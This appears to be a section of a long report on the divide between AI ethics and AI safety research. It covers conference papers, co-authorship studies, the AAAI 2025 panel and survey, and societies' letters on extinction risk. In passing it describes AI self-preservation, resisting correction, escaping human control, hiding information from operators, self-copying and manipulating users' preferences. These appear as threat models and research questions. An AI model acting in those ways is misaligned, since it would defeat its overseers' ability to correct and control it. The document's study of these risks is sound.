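The clear case in 2018 was a paper on "incorrigibility", the tendency to resist correction that IEEE's committee had warned about. In 2025 it was a paper on whether AI agents drift away from the goals people give them. The possible cases include a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race and a 2025 paper on whether AI companies had kept their promises to the White House. Even counting the possible cases, the share of such papers fell from about 12% in 2018 to under 3% in 2025.

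Titles are a crude guide because a paper with a bland title may discuss extinction at length, and 32 talks are a small sample. The last row also understates near-term harms because it leaves out papers on privacy, health misinformation, working conditions and many other topics. Still, none of the 236 titles from 2025 contains "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic" or "superintelligence".

The calls for papers changed in the same direction. AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists about thirty topics, including "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" (scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check directly). It no longer lists "human-level AI". The organisers particularly wanted papers "grounded in real-world AI deployments", which suits research on hiring software much better than research on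 systems that nobody has built.

Safety researchers also needed the conference less than ethics researchers did. They often circulate new results as preprints and blog posts, and the large machine learning conferences accept their technical papers. Economists and philosophers who studied AI had fewer places to present their work.

### The comparison with FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also began in 2018. It grew out of research on the use of machine learning in important decisions about people's lives, and was never meant to cover both groups' concerns.

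*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the papers from FAccT's first four years and found that 69% dealt with fairness. Among papers that used a ready-made dataset, the three most popular datasets concerned income, criminal reoffending and credit. Laufer and colleagues had planned to sort papers under fairness, accountability and transparency, then added "long-term impact" after reading a sample. This category applied to 17% of papers, but its most common subject was trust and disinformation, so very little of that 17% was about catastrophic risk.

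AIES papers were more abstract than FAccT papers over the same four years. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) rated 58% of FAccT papers and 48% of AIES papers as concrete. About half of the AIES papers took no position on whether AI treats some groups worse than others, compared with a quarter of FAccT papers. AIES therefore had more room for general or speculative work, such as research on loss of control, but few of its authors wrote about that risk.

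### Who writes papers with whom?

Sharing a conference might still have led the groups to work together. The largest study of whether it did is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AIES, FAccT, NeurIPS and ICML. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers on other topics. This left 6,442 papers, 535 of them from AIES.

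Each paper's score was the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics.

Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but against each group separately. If these authors had chosen partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a group, so the divide is fairly large.

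But the three percentages are consistent only if every author counted belongs to one side or the other, and 51% of the authors had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded them or assigned each to a side. Either choice obscures the researchers most likely to connect the two fields.

The keywords also define "safety" broadly enough to include explainability, interpretability and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A paper on how to explain why a bank's software refused someone a loan could therefore count as safety research, although it is about a near-term harm. The study measures a divide between two vocabularies, which only partly matches the divide between catastrophic risk and near-term harms.

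### Who connects the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors to find the people who connect safety and ethics researchers. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Carla, Ben connects Ana to Carla. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors appeared in 58% of the shortest chains between the two groups, and the top 5% appeared in 88%.

Roytburg and Miller concluded that cooperation depends on a handful of people. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains and the top 5% on 86%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, which would be true in almost any field. Better evidence is that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations that were within a group from 83.1% to 90.7%.

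The groups are also closer than the word "schism" suggests. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. That is below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, who are themselves rather scattered.

None of this is direct evidence of whether AIES brought the two groups together, because Roytburg and Miller don't give separate collaboration figures for each conference. Co-authorship is also a demanding standard, since two people could argue at AIES and change each other's minds without ever writing a paper together.

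### Do they discuss each other's work?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It compares 1,775 ethics papers, all from AIES and FAccT, with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of safety laboratories. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

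The study classified 95.4% of papers as "disengagement." Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, though only 1.5% of ethics papers did.

A paper could be classed as "disengagement" just for keeping to its subject, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the category as a deliberate refusal to engage. Someone who measures bias in speech recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. It is more telling that 75% of the ethics papers never referred to safety research and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics research.

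The scores are uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the check was not fully independent.

They also found that words about catastrophic risk appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers, which supports the count from titles. But they treated everything published at AIES as ethics, so the 2018 paper on incorrigibility would count as an ethics paper. AIES had invited work on controlling AI from the start, yet eight years later these two researchers, who wanted to bring the fields together, used it to represent the ethics side.

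The two fields did overlap on some topics, such as how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and how to teach systems human values. Papers that engaged seriously with the other field were especially likely to be about values. A safety researcher may have a method for training a model to follow a set of values but need an ethics researcher's work on whose values to choose. The ethics researcher, in turn, needs a method for getting a model to follow them.

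### What participants thought

Nobody seems to have surveyed AIES participants on whether the conference brought the groups together. The 2025 organizers were pleased with its range of disciplines and described researchers from computer science, philosophy, social science and law who "gather to learn from each other". But a conference can mix disciplines without mixing views about risk, since a lawyer and a programmer may both work on discrimination.

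Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria and one of that year's keynote speakers, warned that AI ethics was at risk of disappearing from debates about responsible AI. She objected to a shift in those debates from "ethics to safety" and from harm to risk. Some ethics researchers evidently saw safety as a rival for attention, which makes a shared conference harder to run.

Roytburg and Miller wanted more shared venues and praised a newer organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), as an "inaugural act of unification". AIES had tried something similar seven years earlier and was in their own dataset, so they apparently didn't see it as much of a meeting place for the two groups.

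FAccT's experience suggests that a shared venue may do more to expose researchers to other fields than to improve peer review. Laufer and colleagues asked people involved in the conference how far it had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, and the average answer was 3.95 out of 5. When they asked how reviewers from different backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review, the average was only 3.11. These numbers are rough because only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, but they fit a common complaint that people enjoy hearing from other fields more than having their work judged by them.

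### A second attempt in Paris

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is Stuart Russell, refers to both groups in its name. About 700 people attended its first conference, held on 6–7 February 2025, shortly before a government summit on AI, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Admission was free but by invitation, and people had to submit a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

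The second conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The programme covered both groups' concerns. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* emphasised calls for international "red lines" that no AI developer may cross. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* (2026), speakers on another panel discussed human values and social norms, and one presented an index of AI and human rights. German researchers ran a workshop on working across disciplines (DFKI, 2026).

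That is a broader mix than AIES had in 2025, but AIES also had a broad mix in its first year. Roytburg and Miller noticed that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so people could attend for three days and hear only from their own side. They proposed tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Required co-authorship would at least produce some joint work. Mixed reviewing is riskier because people at FAccT had a lukewarm view of it, and safety researchers who disliked their reviews could easily go back to posting their papers online.

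## What did the AAAI panel of 2025 and its survey find?

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the panel's work on ethics and safety, treated loss of control as a serious danger, whereas AAAI's 2008–09 panel had wanted to tell the public it was unlikely. In the survey that accompanied the new report, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 70% opposed pausing AGI research until people could control the results. These opinions date from 2024–25, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

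### The panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, invited 24 experienced AI researchers to join the panel. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting in January. Another 15 people contributed to individual chapters. AAAI (2025) published the report, *Future of AI Research*, that March. It covers 17 subjects, from reasoning and hardware to sustainability and geopolitics (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*).

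Rossi hoped policymakers, funders and journalists would read the report, so the panel limited the technical detail. Each chapter has its own chair or chairs and mainly reflects the views of a few specialists. Rossi's introduction contains no shared verdict on catastrophic risk.

AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most respondents came from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%). Rossi did not report in her introduction how many people AAAI had invited, so readers can't work out the response rate.

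Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. 36% answered those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot).

AAAI didn't say how many people answered the questions on ethics and safety, but nearly all the percentages in that chapter match a whole number of people out of 160. For example, 49.38% is 79 out of 160. So about 160 people probably answered, a third of the total. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and this sample wasn't random, because researchers who cared about ethics were presumably more likely to answer.

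### Why the two communities split

Russell and Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first discussed the terms "ethics" and "safety", which they considered imprecise and overlapping. Keeping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians is a safety issue, while unfair discrimination by a risk-assessment program is an ethical one. A recommendation system that gradually leads people to believe conspiracy theories raises both concerns.

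Conitzer and Russell called it misleading to assume, as people often do, that ethics researchers study immediate harms while safety researchers study future ones, such as extinction. They argued that AI can already be unsafe, and that it would be morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

They traced the split to the field's history. AI had been through several "winters", when funding dried up after researchers promised too much. Other computer scientists were sceptical of the field, and before deep learning succeeded, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to others, such as Nick Bostrom.

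As AI came into wide use, the people who worried about it mostly formed two communities. One considered the consequences, including mass unemployment and loss of control, if machines became more capable than people at everything. The other focused on immediate harms and found a bit more support among academic AI researchers, which led to the AIES and FAccT conferences. Some in this second community suspected companies of emphasising extreme outcomes to make their products seem more important and to distract people from harms they were already causing.

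Conitzer and Russell wondered whether a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity. It might, if investors conclude that anything so dangerous must also be very valuable. But a company's motives for repeating a warning are poor evidence of whether it is true.

They called the division an "artificial schism" and also pointed out that it was never complete, since both communities had long campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons. They were right that the subjects overlap, but studies of co-authorship suggest that the researchers have mostly divided anyway.

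### The argument about control

Conitzer and Russell quoted the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They then summarised the modern argument that people are bad at specifying what they want, so AI systems will very likely pursue objectives that differ from people's. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. A capable system would also probably try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its objective, as IEEE's committee had argued, so people may be unable to stop it.

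Conitzer and Russell went further than the committee, calling such goals "logical necessities" for almost any objective. That overstates the point, because survival would be of little use to a system built to do one short task and then switch itself off.

They presented the argument as the reasoning of one community, but also called loss of control the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than humans. Their list of main takeaways is milder. It includes cybercrime and autonomous weapons as threats that need immediate attention but leaves out loss of control, so an official who read only the list could miss the most serious danger in the chapter.

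Conitzer and Russell thought that some futuristic ideas had already become real. Developers could now guide a leading AI system partly with an English sentence telling it, for example, to respond as a wise and peaceful person would. Most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. But Conitzer and Russell considered current alignment methods extremely brittle and weren't sure that any of them was the right approach.

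More capable AI had also made older problems worse. In romance scams, criminals used AI to change their faces during video calls. Researchers had generated highly toxic molecules just by flipping a sign in a program meant to avoid them, so that it sought them instead. The same technique could help someone cause a catastrophe, which supports the claim that near-term and long-term risks are connected.

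### Questions for researchers

The chapter contains nearly thirty open questions and few answers. One is whether to check a system for ethical and safety problems during design, just before release, or continuously while people use it. Conitzer and Russell also asked whether anyone could formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this was "hopeless in the age of neural networks". The 2009 panel had recommended research on verification, but developers had since turned to systems whose behaviour is much harder to verify.

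They asked what early warning signs might show that AI systems were escaping human control. This question is useful because researchers can study it without first agreeing on how likely an escape is. For instance, a team could test whether an agent hides information from its operators or copies itself without permission, and track how the results change as agents improve.

Other questions concerned values. If AI systems should bring about futures that people prefer, developers need some way to combine the preferences of billions of people who disagree, and perhaps of people who don't exist yet. They must also prevent a system from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a system meant to keep its users content could persuade them to want very little.

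AI research has rarely gone through an institutional review board. Conitzer and Russell asked whether it should, for example when developers train a model on the whole web or build a system for children. They also asked whether conferences should train reviewers to assess impact statements consistently. NeurIPS had introduced those statements five years earlier, but they still considered this an open problem.

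Academics are well suited to study these questions because they have no duty to shareholders, but they can't afford to build the leading models. Conitzer and Russell asked whether universities needed far more computing power and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest.

### What respondents thought about ethics and safety

About two-thirds of respondents (67.5%) considered ethics, safety and value alignment relevant to their own research. Each of the other questions seems to have allowed several answers, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

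| Subject | Answers reported |
|---|---|
| Pressing ethical challenges | Misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%), responsibility (49.38%) |
| Ways to address AI safety | Multidisciplinary approaches (85.5%), education (74.38%), technical research (71.88%), regulation (60.62%) |
| Ways to bring the two communities together | Joint conferences (76.25%), multidisciplinary education (64.38%) |

The top three challenges are near-term harms or apply mainly to them. AAAI gave no figure for loss of control or extinction. If respondents could choose either, presumably fewer than 49% did, but the share could have been close to that or close to zero.

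Only 55.63% thought the two communities should coordinate more effectively instead of working in isolation. If 160 people answered, that is 89 people, and the excess over 50% is well within the margin of error. The most popular remedy was joint conferences, though AIES began as one in 2018 and later focused mostly on near-term harms. Respondents may have thought a conference with better rules would do better, but the published results don't specify those rules.

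In written comments, some respondents asked for legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought AI ethics was too vague and too political to achieve much. One respondent complained that their students graduated and did "exactly the opposite of what the world needs".

### The chapter on AGI

Three people from outside the panel contributed to the AGI chapter: Peter Norvig of Google, Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research, and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to have warned about losing control of AI.

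The chapter covers what AI systems still did badly. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the problems included poor long-term planning and no structured memory of past events. Systems also couldn't learn continuously, so a model would not retain a correction unless someone retrained it or stored the correction for it to read. The field also had no formal definition of AGI or agreed test for it.

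The question that attracted the most attention was about scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. About 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reported that 84% thought neural networks alone would be insufficient.

Many respondents seem to have expected a partial return to symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and facts. In the chapter on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. It isn't clear how to measure that share. If a neural network writes a conventional program and runs it to solve a problem, people might disagree about whether the whole system is mostly neural or mostly symbolic.

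*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, reports that on one of several questions about risk, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. These aims are compatible, since most people who work on AGI would say they also want an acceptable balance. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "acceptable" meant.

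The answers about a halt are more informative, because supporting one would mean giving something up. The Decoder reported that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. According to RTInsights, the majority either didn't support a halt or thought one would be unenforceable. If the 70% includes both groups, some of them may have wanted a halt in principle but doubted that China, the United States and a dozen companies would all observe it.

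Conitzer and Russell wrote in the same report that the world lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's ethical and safety risks. Most respondents to the AGI questions were unwilling to pause AGI research until those means existed. They may have thought AGI was too distant to require a pause, or that a pause would stop other useful research, since the methods that could lead to AGI often also improve medical or scientific tools.

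Yet 82% of respondents thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be under public control. Public control could mean anything from strict regulation to state ownership, but any form of it would be a large change for the leading AI companies. Corporate researchers, who would lose control of their own products, made up only 19% of all respondents.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that the panel summed up these answers as "a cautious yet forward-moving approach". That is a fair description if respondents expected public control to come before AGI. If they expected companies to continue as they were and governments to take control afterwards, the approach was not very cautious, because a company that had lost control of a system could not hand it over to a government.

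### The chapter on hype

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried about exaggeration. He chaired the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which describes how excessive promises had repeatedly led to disappointment and funding cuts. In one of its examples, social scientists studied how to help truck drivers who would lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. They relied on wildly optimistic forecasts, and the trucks did not arrive when predicted.

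About 79% of those who answered Brooks's questions agreed with him that the current perception of AI's capabilities did not match reality. AAAI also reported that 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, but the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which assumes that it was.

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perception of AI was a year or two behind the technology. Respondents who thought perception didn't match reality could have meant that people underestimated AI or that they overestimated it, but the chapter on perception treats their answers as support for the second view.

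The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because overestimating AI may lead people to spend money and attention on dangers that are still far away, while underestimating it may leave them without safeguards when the dangers arrive. The second mistake could be much harder to correct.

### What changed after 2009

Seven of the panelists named in the new report are also on AAAI's list of the earlier panelists: Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Bart Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. Horvitz and Selman chaired the first panel.

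The 2025 report's chapter on ethics and safety contains no reassurance about loss of control like the first panel's. Conitzer and Russell explained why an advanced system might escape control, whereas Horvitz and Selman had rejected the possibility without giving reasons. The co-chairs knew of no malicious use of AI in 2009, but the 2025 panel could cite a man who had used ChatGPT to help plan a bombing.

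Horvitz later recalled that the first panel had kept near-term and long-term concerns in separate subgroups. The second panel put both into one chapter. This made it easier to notice connections, such as the use of drug-discovery software to design poisons, but loss of control got less space than it might have had in its own chapter.

Conitzer and Russell did not mention the 2009 panel, but they also suggested an explanation for its attitude. If AI researchers avoided speculation because earlier promises had embarrassed the field, some of their scepticism about superintelligence was a professional habit. Caution about promises is healthy, but it can also lead people to dismiss warnings, even though false promises and false warnings have very different consequences.

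None of this proves that the seven returning panelists changed their minds. Conitzer and Russell hadn't been on the first panel, and Russell had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years. The chapter might have read quite differently with other chairs, as Brooks's chapter did.

### The press and the "dead end"

Most coverage was about scaling. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* wrongly reported that 76% of 475 researchers doubted that large language models would lead to AGI. The survey question was about "current AI approaches", which include much more than language models, and only some of the 475 answered it. If the share who answered was similar to those for reasoning and embodied AI, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, rather than 361.

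Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* also used the phrase "dead end" and quoted the view that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced". TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* attributes that remark to Russell, speaking to New Scientist. Russell therefore doubted that scaling was a sensible path and also thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Readers who found the survey reassuring may not have realised that someone could hold both views.

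The results also fit into a wider dispute between universities and companies. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers saw company leaders' talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing. Rossi was wary of the term AGI and said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people meant different things by it. If it implied replacing people, she preferred AI that augments human intelligence.

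In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cited the survey's 76% figure as evidence that companies were not close to building AI that could threaten humanity. It concluded that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. But it accepted that nobody had solved the alignment problem and that developing superintelligence without a solution would be extremely risky.

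The survey supports this conclusion only weakly, because the question was about a method and didn't specify a date. A respondent could have thought that scaling would fail and that someone would find the missing idea within two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that did ask about dates, in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. A forecast that moved by 13 years in one year is a poor basis for deciding that there is plenty of time.

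### Researchers' responses and the panel discussions

The report seems to have been useful to computing researchers mainly for planning. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American group that helps set directions for computing research, held roundtables with AAAI Fellows during and shortly after the 2025 conference. The CCC's task force described this work as a complement to AAAI's panel in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). People worried about superintelligence were slower to notice the report, and van der Weij had not seen anyone post it before sharing it on LessWrong.

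AAAI held public discussions of several chapters. UMBC, a university in Maryland, advertised a free webinar on AGI for 16 June 2025, with Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University as panelists and Rossi as moderator. AIhub published a recording of the AGI discussion that December in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

More recordings followed in 2026. AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), on perception and reality, came out on 2 January. In AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel AI reasoning* (2026), released a week later, Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University discussed what guarantees AI reasoning could offer and why AI systems shouldn't imitate human reasoning. AIhub posted a discussion of sustainability in February.

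### The scaling answers in late 2026

AI advanced quickly after the survey. In July 2025, Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By September 2026, OpenAI had built what it called an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and AI was starting to speed up its own development. OpenAI raised serious safety questions that it had not resolved.

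Four researchers at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, as Johnson reported for the University of California. Johnson also noted that in a test reported in March 2025, the month AAAI published its survey, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

This progress doesn't settle whether the 76% were wrong, because the survey asked them about scaling alone. Developers have also changed how they train models and how long the models work on a problem before answering. But anyone who concluded from the figure that very capable AI was far off made a mistake.

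One survey question, from Brooks's chapter, was whether AI researchers should keep a public record of predictions about AI's capabilities and check them regularly. AAAI reported that 59% agreed, but its figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. A record with dates and a definition of AGI would have made it possible to test the respondents' own forecast.

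## What have professional societies said about extinction and superintelligence since 2023?

Professional societies have said very little about extinction or superintelligence in their own names. Well over 100,000 people, including at least two former presidents of AAAI, have signed public letters from 2023 and 2025 about AI's most extreme risks, but no professional society seems to have signed one. BCS, the British computing society, came closest to an official position, which was that AI does not threaten humanity's existence. Nineteen current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI wrote a letter about AI's risks that did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

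### Three public letters

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. In total, 31,810 people signed the letter.

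The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

The Future of Life Institute launched the third letter on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have since signed it. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a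 Prohibition*, 2026).

None of the letters included a request to professional societies. Some of the evidence cited in the pause letter came from conferences, including a 2022 AIES paper on AI as a factor in existential risk and a 2021 FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models. The researchers who wrote the FAccT paper criticized the letter in a reply through the DAIR Institute, a research group, as part of the pushback described in CSET's *Worth Knowing*.

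### Who signed

Some signatories gave a post at a society beside their names, which identifies them but doesn't show that anyone else at the society agreed. On the Center for AI Safety's list, Richard Tong appears as chair of IEEE's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee and Albert Efimov as chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. Goetz Neuneck appears as co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists, which had compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2018.

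Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed the extinction statement. As co-chairs of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, they had recommended telling the public that a large-scale loss of control was unlikely, so their public message had changed from reassurance to warning. David McAllester and Sheila McIlraith, who took part in the same study, signed too. The four didn't necessarily change their estimates, because a person can think that extinction is unlikely and still think that preventing it should be a priority.

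Vincent Conitzer and Russell also signed, nearly two years before AAAI published their chapter on ethics and safety. An official who read the chapter as the verdict of AAAI's experts would have found both names on the list of signatories.

### The letter from AAAI's presidents

AAAI hosts a letter from 19 people who were its past, current or incoming leaders at the time, including everyone who had been president since 1999. The letter is undated, but it lists Francesca Rossi as president and Stephen Smith as president-elect, so it dates from Rossi's term, which began in 2022. Most of the signatories worked at universities, though Rossi was at IBM, Horvitz at Microsoft and Manuela Veloso at JPMorgan Chase.

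The letter was meant to offer "a balanced perspective" on progress in AI. It begins with benefits, such as cancer screening and the discovery of protein structures, and then lists errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. Bad actors could include someone who uses AI to make a weapon that kills millions, but the letter gives no examples of misuse, large or small.

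The requests were fairly modest. The presidents asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications "insightfully" and stop criminal uses. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and share information about safety and fairness. They also asked AAAI members to expand their work on safety and ethics, and flagship conferences to include tracks on these subjects.

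The presidents mentioned "longer-term effects of AI on people and society" once, as something that conferences and workshops already studied. They did not comment on a pause or on whether people could lose control of AI.

Selman also signed the pause letter, where the Future of Life Institute listed him as a past president of AAAI, and both he and Horvitz signed the extinction statement. At least two of the 19 therefore thought extinction deserved global attention but signed a letter that left it out. A joint letter may reveal little about its signers' individual views because, as with the Asilomar principles, a text that many people must approve tends to include only what none of them objects to.

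### BCS and the "force for good"

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, wrote an open letter and opened it for signatures on 7 June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement. Taylor (2023) covered the letter for Fortune in July. According to BCS, more than 1,370 people had signed by the time it published the letter, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the entrepreneur Ken Olisa. BCS's selected list of signatories, *The future of AI*, includes Max Bramer, who chaired the society's specialist group on AI.

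The letter begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicts that AI will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". It calls for Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for people who work in AI, backed by a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation.

BCS predicted that AI would do good only if people made the right decisions, but it put no such condition on its denial. The wrong decisions could presumably do harm, and BCS gave no reason why that harm would stop short of a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signatories did not believe AI would "grow up like The Terminator". The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had also blamed science fiction for public fears.

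Some people may have signed the BCS open letter mainly to support international standards. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* said that signing meant agreeing that Britain could help lead on those standards. The sentence about existential threats came further down, in the letter itself. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* nonetheless put the denial of an existential threat in its opening line.

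BCS also opposed a pause. Its fellows' technical advisory group argued that some countries and organisations would ignore a halt, giving bad actors an advantage. This is a serious objection, and the pause letter only partly met it by asking for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". But the objection is about whether a pause would work, so even someone who expected a catastrophe could accept it. The same objection may also apply to BCS's own plan. Parmar wanted licensed professionals who followed standards recognised across borders, and the countries that would ignore a pause might ignore those standards too. BCS could reply that standards are much easier to follow than a pause, which is true of most standards but probably not of one strict enough to prevent a catastrophe.

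BCS wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. Such rules would come too late for a system that escaped during training or testing, before anyone used it.

### Whose opinion is it?

A society has an official position when its governing body, or a committee authorized to speak for it, adopts one. The BCS letter comes close to an official position because the society wrote and circulated it and its chief executive publicly defended it. ACM's policy committees spoke officially in 2023 when they warned that generative AI could cause "catastrophic harm", though they did not explain the phrase.

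The letter from AAAI's presidents does not appear to be an official AAAI statement. They described themselves as researchers who had served in leadership positions, and wrote that their views did not "necessarily reflect those of their institutions". By "institutions" they may have meant only their employers, but nothing in the letter suggests that AAAI's Executive Council voted on it. AAAI does not seem to have adopted any official position on extinction.

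Only a survey can show what a society's members think. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 70% of those who answered the question about a pause opposed one, but respondents had chosen which subjects to answer questions on. BCS doesn't appear to have polled its members about its letter, which people outside the society could also sign.

AAAI seems to have taken no position on a pause. It would be a mistake to cite the survey as the society's opposition to one, or Selman's title on the pause letter as its leaders' support.

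Publication can also be mistaken for endorsement. In July 2026, AAAI's website published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The paper proposes a treaty that would stop research leading towards superintelligence through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admitted that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Neither AAAI nor IASEAI endorsed the proposal by publishing it.

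### A society founded for the purpose

According to the CDAC Network, an affiliate, IASEAI's founders began work on it when momentum towards international cooperation had stalled after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the association's first conference ended with a ten-point call to action setting out priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry.

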